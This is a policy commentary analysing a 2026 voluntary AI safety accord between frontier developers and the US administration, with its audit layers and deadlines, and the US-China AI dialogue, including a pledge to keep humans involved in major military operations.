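On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord with Trump. A commentary published by Mondaq describes four layers of checks for developers of frontier models:

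1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training as well as after release. It watches for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and for models that enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team tests whether that monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator tests it again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of reports and makes sure that managers fix the problems.

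None of these layers includes a freeze, and a company could sign without giving anything up. The accord is therefore a loose version of a join-and-keep rule, in which inspectors arrive some time after members join. CNA, citing a White House statement, reports that the signatories met administration officials on 3 December and set dates for several steps.

| Date | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
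| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance (an aim, not a firm commitment) |

The timetable is tight enough to test whether the companies are serious, and anyone will soon be able to see whether they have named their auditors. But if a company hires its auditor on the last permitted day, its board is supposed to review compliance only a month later. The first reviews may therefore focus more on whether the committees and procedures exist than on whether they catch dangerous behaviour.

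The accord's larger weakness is that the companies choose and pay their own auditors. The accord sets no qualifications for them and does not require anyone to publish their findings, so competitors may never learn what an auditor found. If Google promised to stop training whenever OpenAI did, an unpublished report to OpenAI's board would not help Google decide whether to keep its promise. The companies could make the accord more useful for this purpose by agreeing to share the findings, perhaps at the regular meetings on safety standards that it calls for.

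Easy terms may have helped persuade reluctant companies to join. Google and Meta both signed, though BetaKit noted that neither had signed the Paris Call, which included a promise to shut down faulty systems. But Trump personally invited the executives to the White House, and few companies would want to refuse a president who could regulate them, so they might have accepted stricter terms too.

Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the agreement means the United States will continue to let developers regulate themselves. But the accord suggests that lawmakers might one day turn the four layers into law. They could then require every frontier developer to have an auditor, including companies that did not sign. Those auditors could check whether a developer was complying with a freeze, though the requirement would not itself impose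 one.

### The US-China dialogue

Four days before the accord, the White House announced the results of Xi's visit to Washington. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the two governments would hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November, and open a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. They had not made clear which incidents would count or what each government would have to disclose.

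The channel could matter for a later freeze because a government that learns quickly about an accident on the other side is less likely to mistake it for an attack. It requires very little, though, and progress seems to have been slow. Bessent described the plans again on 10 November, but VOA noted that he did not say whether the channel was working.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced the main result the next day, saying both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). VOA reports that no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement. The Chinese account was broader and vaguer. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026),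 Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control.

In November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version extends the principle to other major military operations, which would be real progress if both governments applied it. But nobody has defined a major operation or said how much a person must do to count as involved, so an officer who approves hundreds of machine recommendations an hour might qualify. Neither country could easily see how the other's commanders make decisions, so the promise would be much harder to check than a limit on large data centres.

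The agreement also leaves both countries free to build more capable models, and Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition". The two leaders could probably agree on it for that reason, so it is poor evidence that either would accept a limit on training. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese side announced greater cooperation on AI, but that the summit produced no major breakthrough.

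The dispute over chips got worse on 16 November, three days before the meeting, when the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote use of advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The United States could offer to lift some of the restrictions in exchange for a joint freeze, but so far American officials have presented them as a way to stay ahead.
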